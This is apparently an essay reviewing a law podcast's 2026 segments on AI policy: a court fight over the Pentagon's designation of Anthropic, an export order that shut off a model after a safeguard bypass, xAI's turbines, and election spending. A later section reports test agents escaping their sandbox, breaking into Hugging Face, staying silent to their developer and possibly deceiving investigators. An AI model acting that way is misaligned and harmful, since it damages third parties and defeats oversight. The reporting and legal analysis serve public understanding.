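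Both decisions can stand because they concern different statutes, as the government had told the appeals court in early September. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The ruling did not revive Hegseth's wider boycott.

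Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for contractors. Frazier, who had been on the April panel, also disagreed with the ruling in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), faulting the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own statements described different threats.

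The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, but a divided panel and a conflicting judgment in California improve Anthropic's chances.

### How an export rule switched off Fable 5

By June Anthropic had a second dispute, this time with a regulator. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to the public. It limited the sister model, Mythos 5, to a restricted group because of that model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within days researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main cloud providers, reported a way round Fable's safeguards. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, by keepingpacenews, reports that Amazon told senior officials on the Thursday evening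 and that the Commerce Department acted by the following evening.

It did so with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The department can send one without first publishing a rule or consulting anybody. The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Although the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, they became unavailable to everyone within hours.

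Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. A French engineer in San Francisco could not be given access either, even if she worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic then had to work out which users were foreign. An online AI service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but it normally has no reason to ask for a passport. Business customers make this harder because they give their staff access and build the model into products for other people. The company could have set up citizenship checks eventually, but the order applied at once, and serving any unverified user might violate it. Shutting the models down for everyone was the quickest safe way to comply.

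Rational Security discussed the letter twice, first in "Model Misbehavior", a segment of the "Predestination" edition of 18 June. According to Lawfare's notes, the administration said Anthropic had recklessly refused to fix a dangerous flaw, while Anthropic called the flaw narrow and not serious, and the order a misunderstanding.

The government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If someone can strip the safeguards from a model that is good at breaking into computers, the damage may be done before ordinary rule-making starts. But nationality was a poor match for the problem. An American criminal could exploit the same flaw, and a foreign hospital could have been using the model to secure its network. Export law was probably attractive because it was fast and Commerce needed no new power from Congress to use it.

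The panel returned to the subject on 26 June in *The “Happy FrAIday” Edition*. Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026) called the letter a "kill switch" and discussed a lawsuit that the start-up Legion LegalTech had filed against the government four days earlier on statutory and constitutional grounds.

A plaintiff in Legion's position did not receive the letter, so it has to show that losing the models injured it. *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End* names the Export Control Reform Act as the letter's legal basis, and that act exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. The plaintiff can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department acted entirely outside the act. It could argue, for example, that a person who types a question and reads the answer has not received an export, because the model never leaves Anthropic's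 servers.

The order kept Anthropic's strongest public models off the market only temporarily. In November the company released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, for general use. The order may have a longer-lasting effect as a precedent. Recorded Future's *The Shift* described the episode as a move towards treating frontier models as strategic assets instead of ordinary software, and advised businesses not to depend on a single model.

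### xAI's turbines and the military's use of Grok

The June edition opened with a case in which the government took an AI company's side. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. It alleged that xAI had built dozens of gas-fired turbines to power a data centre in Mississippi without the necessary permits, and that the pollution reached nearby, mostly Black communities. The act lets private citizens bring such suits, partly because officials may fail to enforce it. The Justice Department intervened to have the suit thrown out, and Anderson and colleagues said it had never done this before in a citizen suit against a private company.

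The department argued that shutting down the turbines would threaten national security, because the military relied on xAI's Grok Gov model, including in connection with the Iran war. It also argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so private citizens cannot enforce federal law if the executive objects.

If the military does depend on Grok, a judge would have good reason to hesitate before cutting off the model's power. But that mainly affects the remedy. A court could find that xAI broke the law and then fine it, or give it time to obtain permits or install cleaner equipment. The constitutional argument is much broader, because it would let an administration stop any citizen suit it disliked, even if the defendant had nothing to do with defence. Supporters can reply that voters can hold a president, but not a private group, responsible for how the law is enforced.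 The Supreme Court has allowed environmental citizen suits for decades without squarely settling the constitutional question.

Unlike Anthropic, Musk had not resisted the government. In March, Wittes summarised Musk's position as a promise that Grok would do anything the government wanted. Rozenshtein thought this perfectly coherent, but warned that a company that takes this position under one president has to live with it under the next. The government's positions on the two companies also affect each other, because each supplier the Pentagon excludes makes it more dependent on those that remain, which strengthens its claim that a court must not disturb them.

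### AI money in a New York primary

"Grok the Vote", in the same edition, was about the companies' influence on government. The AI industry and people worried about AI safety together spent more than $40 million on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Most of the attention was on Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's main bill on the safety of frontier models. Anderson and colleagues described the race as something of a national referendum on whether voters cared about regulating AI. Bores lost to Micah Lasher that week.

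The result is weak evidence about what voters think of AI. A primary in one Manhattan district also depends on endorsements, local reputation and many other issues, and heavy spending by both camps makes it hard to tell what effect either had. The result could still influence politicians elsewhere. A legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it may attract millions of dollars in opposition and that safety donors may spend heavily in response.

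The segment also covered using AI to persuade voters directly. Political parties in Malaysia were reaching people through chatbots. A study released in Washington that week had found that frontier models were perhaps more persuasive than ever and possibly less politically neutral than some people assumed.

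## AI incidents and differences over AI risk: segments since July 2026

In the second half of 2026, the show's AI segments were more about what AI systems had done or might do than about what the government was doing to AI companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Lawfare's *The “Hugging Ukraine” Edition* of 31 July called this the first publicly confirmed case of an AI system carrying out a sophisticated attack on a third party on its own initiative. In the segment "Thinking Outside the Box", Anderson, Wittes, Frazier, McBrien and Anastasiia Lapatina, Lawfare's Ukraine fellow, discussed how well anyone can control frontier models and who should be liable when one goes rogue.

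On 3 September Frazier discussed OpenAI's own account of the break-in and an outside investigation with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026) report in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face complained. An OpenAI employee had shut down a smaller breach in May without raising the alarm. Salib thought the employee's silence made sense only if staff routinely saw their models go out of bounds. Between three and eight of the agents considered warning OpenAI, but no warning arrived. The investigators could not establish what stopped the attack.

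Lawfare mentioned in its July notes that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety refusals for the test. That suggested a fairly comforting explanation, since the models OpenAI sells keep theirs. But by September, Salib understood that the models had been through much of the standard training against bad behaviour.

Liability is easier to assign here than it will be in other cases, because one company built the models, designed the sandbox and ran the test. But existing law doesn't fit the incident well. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but it would have to show what a reasonably careful laboratory does in a field with few settled standards, and courts in many states restrict negligence claims for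 purely financial losses. The breach in May would help its case, because OpenAI would find it harder to call this accident unforeseeable after that warning.

Under strict liability, as in the 2024 "wild animal" take, Hugging Face would not have to prove a lack of care. The main objection is that laboratories run these tests to find dangerous abilities before release, and a company liable for every accident might test less, though it might also build better sandboxes. Liability is much harder to decide if a customer instructs the model, or if a stranger has modified a model that anyone can download.

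Frazier was more concerned with how the public finds out. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI had noted that these laws probably would not cover this one, because they usually require a threat to life or a certain amount of financial damage. The outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, initially had two days, which OpenAI extended to six. They were unpaid, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis, including one that may have taken part in the attack. Their assignment did not cover the staff decisions that preceded the break-in or a later episode in which agents may have compromised OpenAI's internal systems. Frazier described the arrangement as too small, too poorly resourced and too dependent on the companies' goodwill.

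He had told his students that such tests were like crash-testing a car. Salib said the comparison would hold only if the car knew about the test, conspired with thousands of other cars to fake the result and committed crimes along the way. He wanted compulsory reporting and perhaps continuous outside monitoring, but doubted that they would be enough, because AI systems, unlike crashed aeroplanes, may try to deceive investigators.

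On 13 August, in "The Shawshank Resumption", the panel returned to the incident after OpenAI gave a fuller account of it at the Black Hat security conference. According to the episode notes listed under Lawfare's *The “Cooking With Gas!” Edition*, Anderson, Rozenshtein, Michael Feinberg and Loren Voss discussed what such persistence and cooperation among agents meant for cybersecurity and what could be done about it. Rozenshtein had introduced himself as a law professor on a Lawfare podcast released six days earlier, which suggests that he had not yet joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

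Sherman (2026), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese open-source model had offered a means of defence, which complicates the usual story of competition with China.

### A drone that chose its own target

In "Skynet's the Limit" on 27 August, Anderson, Wittes, Curlee and Alex Zerden, a Lawfare contributing editor, discussed a Russian drone strike and what it meant for the law of war. The drone appears to have killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July, guided by onboard AI with no human directing the final strike. Experts quoted in the segment's summary thought these might be the first killings by a fully autonomous Russian weapon. Lawfare explained that both armies want such weapons partly because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

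No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so the ordinary rules of war apply. The most important are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. An attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to check the target and spare civilians. A state must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use before adopting it.

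All these duties fall on people. If a drone selects its target after launch, the commander has to make the legal judgments beforehand, for an area and a period. That may be possible over open ground where only armoured vehicles are moving, but it is much harder over a city, because the commander cannot know who will be standing next to the target twenty minutes later. The protocol also requires an attacker to call off a strike when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A remote pilot who sees a family pull up at the pumps can do that. Once the link is gone, only the software can call off the strike, and to do so it has to identify correctly what is at the target.

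The deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not by themselves prove a violation. A petrol station that supplies an army can be a lawful target, and the number of deaths must be weighed against what the attacker expected to gain. Whoever launched the drone committed a war crime if they meant it to hit civilians. But if the software misidentified a civilian car as military, a prosecutor would struggle, because most war crimes require some form of intent or knowledge. Russia could still owe reparations, but perhaps no individual would be guilty.

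People who favour autonomous weapons can point out that an artillery shell cannot recognise civilians, and that good software might spare people whom a shell would kill. But a shell lands roughly where a person aimed it, so whether the software is better depends on how reliably it identifies targets in real conditions. Anthropic also objected on grounds of reliability when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous killing.

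### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". The thread drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

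A few days later Amodei published a long essay urging the industry to slow down. Altman and Musk agreed with him, which they rarely do in public, and AI shares fell. Anderson, Frazier, Parloff and Tabatabai discussed these events on 17 September in "P(doom) and Gloom". They asked whether this was the moment AI safety fears reached the mainstream, and whether everyone else should be as worried as the people building the systems.

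The fears clearly reached a new audience. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was organising a briefing for senators. But Axios noted that Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres, so it is hard to know how much of the later political pressure came from Coxon's thread. Employees of frontier AI companies had raised concerns earlier. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 of them had signed a letter in July calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

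The second question depends on how much to trust the estimates. The best-known ones measure different things. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has given 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI, and Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. None is based on a record of similar events, because no such record exists. An engineer may know exactly how a model works in training and still be no better than an economist or a historian at predicting what societies will do with its successors. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take jobs building it.

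Some critics saw Hubinger's post as marketing, because warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. That motive would not apply to Coxon, who had left, or to the researchers who gave similar warnings years before any share offering.

Even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the remaining 1% chance of extinction would amount to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so a sceptic would still have reason to act. The better argument for calm is about timing. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the day could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The agents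 that attacked Hugging Face had shown some skill at two of the three.

On 29 September, Frazier discussed the policy consequences with Bores, Arnold and Purser in *The Policy Implications of the AI Vibe Shift* (2026). By then, President Trump had announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar.

Amodei had addressed the whole industry, and a pause at one company does little while its competitors continue, which is roughly what Coxon meant by a race. A single company's pause may still set a useful precedent, because a company that has stopped once would find it harder to explain why it could never stop for longer.

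### Election videos and diverted chips

At the end of October, in "Deepfake in the Heart of Texas", Anderson, Orpett, Feinberg and Roberts discussed two AI-generated videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual abuse. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Kremlin-linked operation that had used a similar smear against Tim Walz in 2024. The four speakers focused mostly on the foreign interference and on how the Trump administration had dismantled much of the federal government's capacity to counter it.

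The show covered the Nvidia affair on 19 November, and also took up the problem of enforcement, which the 2025 segments had mostly passed over. Lawfare's *The “Alfred Hitchcock’s The Bird Dogs” Edition* described a public quarrel inside the administration. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed Lutnick for failing to blacklist Megaspeed despite months of warnings that it was helping to divert chips to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments then took the unusual step of publishing details of a continuing criminal investigation. Anderson, Bower, Feinberg and Roberts discussed what this revealed about export controls and whether anyone would be held accountable.

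### How worried the regulars are

The show's notes don't give a position on AI risk for Anderson, who chairs the discussions, or for Jurecic. Signed works and transcripts from outside the show record the views of Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wittes, but they cover some questions much better than others.

Frazier has said the most about danger, though he has not given a number. In December 2024 he, Rozenshtein and Salib published "OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?" in Lawfare. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and someone can accept it without expecting a disaster. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (January 2026), Frazier treated an earlier essay by Amodei on the worst outcomes as a useful guide for state and federal regulators. By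 3 September he was telling anyone who thought the Hugging Face story was a publicity stunt to read the agents' messages, which he called weird and "scary in many ways". His tone had sharpened, though he was talking about one incident, not extinction.

Interviews are poor evidence of what the interviewer believes. In *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), it is the guest, Robert Wright, who claims that AI is a threshold on the scale of the whole history of life. Likewise, Frazier's August conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo about delaying superintelligence is a source for Kokotajlo's views.

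Wittes's enthusiasm for Claude doesn't show what he thinks about catastrophic risk either. In the 31 July episode, which covered the break-in at Hugging Face, his object lesson was about using Claude to investigate how many federal crimes exist. In October he described loading congressional precedents into RAGtime and learning what senators may eat and drink on the floor. A person can rely on today's model for legal research and still fear later ones, and even Hubinger works for the company that makes Claude.

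### Which harms, and who should decide

Before the show began, Wittes and Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Future of Violence* (2015) that new technologies were giving individuals destructive power that once belonged to states. On that view, people who misuse models are a more pressing problem than models that escape. It is unclear whether Wittes still ranks the harms that way. His transcribed remarks from March 2026 were about a different danger, an administration punishing a company for refusing its terms.

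Rozenshtein's main concern in 2026 was also government power. In March he had argued that the military should decide, rather than its suppliers, but wanted Congress to set the limits. In June, after the order against Claude Fable 5, he published "A Kill Switch for Frontier AI" in Lawfare. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarised him as arguing that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it.

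In September, Frazier had nearly the opposite worry, that outsiders knew too little about what was happening inside the companies and that the companies had too much choice about what to tell them. The two concerns conflict because a right to inspect laboratories would give the government another way to pressure companies, and an administration that had just blacklisted Anthropic might well use it. But a government that knows little is also dangerous. In June, the government cut off two models within about a day of hearing from Amazon. A law could address both concerns by listing what companies must disclose and what findings would justify a shutdown, and by having a court review the decision.

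They also differ somewhat on how early to regulate. In May 2025, Frazier argued with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute that Congress should get serious about preempting the roughly 1,000 AI bills then before legislatures, mostly in the states. In September 2026, he wanted to study the state reporting laws and how to amend them. This need not be a reversal, since he could want a good state law until Congress passes a better one, but his focus had shifted from the burden of too many rules to the gaps in existing ones. His own example can support either waiting or regulating early. Legislators wrote incident-reporting laws before any such incident had happened, and those laws seem not to have covered the first big one, which is a reason to wait and learn. But without any law, learning from accidents depends on what companies volunteer.

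Rozenshtein's argument for acting early is stronger where the government already has the power to intervene. Officials used export law in June because it was available, and in the next emergency they will use whatever is available. Waiting for Congress therefore lets whoever holds office regulate on grounds that nobody has agreed to in advance.

Wittes's remarks in March point to another check, the supplier's freedom to attach terms to its software. This lets a company act on its conscience, but it doesn't protect the public if another supplier accepts the work, as OpenAI did within hours. Rozenshtein's answer, that elected lawmakers should set the limit, is better in principle, but until Congress does so, a contract term may be the only extra limit. Rozenshtein has since gone to work for the company that insisted on such a term, so anything he now publishes on the question comes from an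 interested party.
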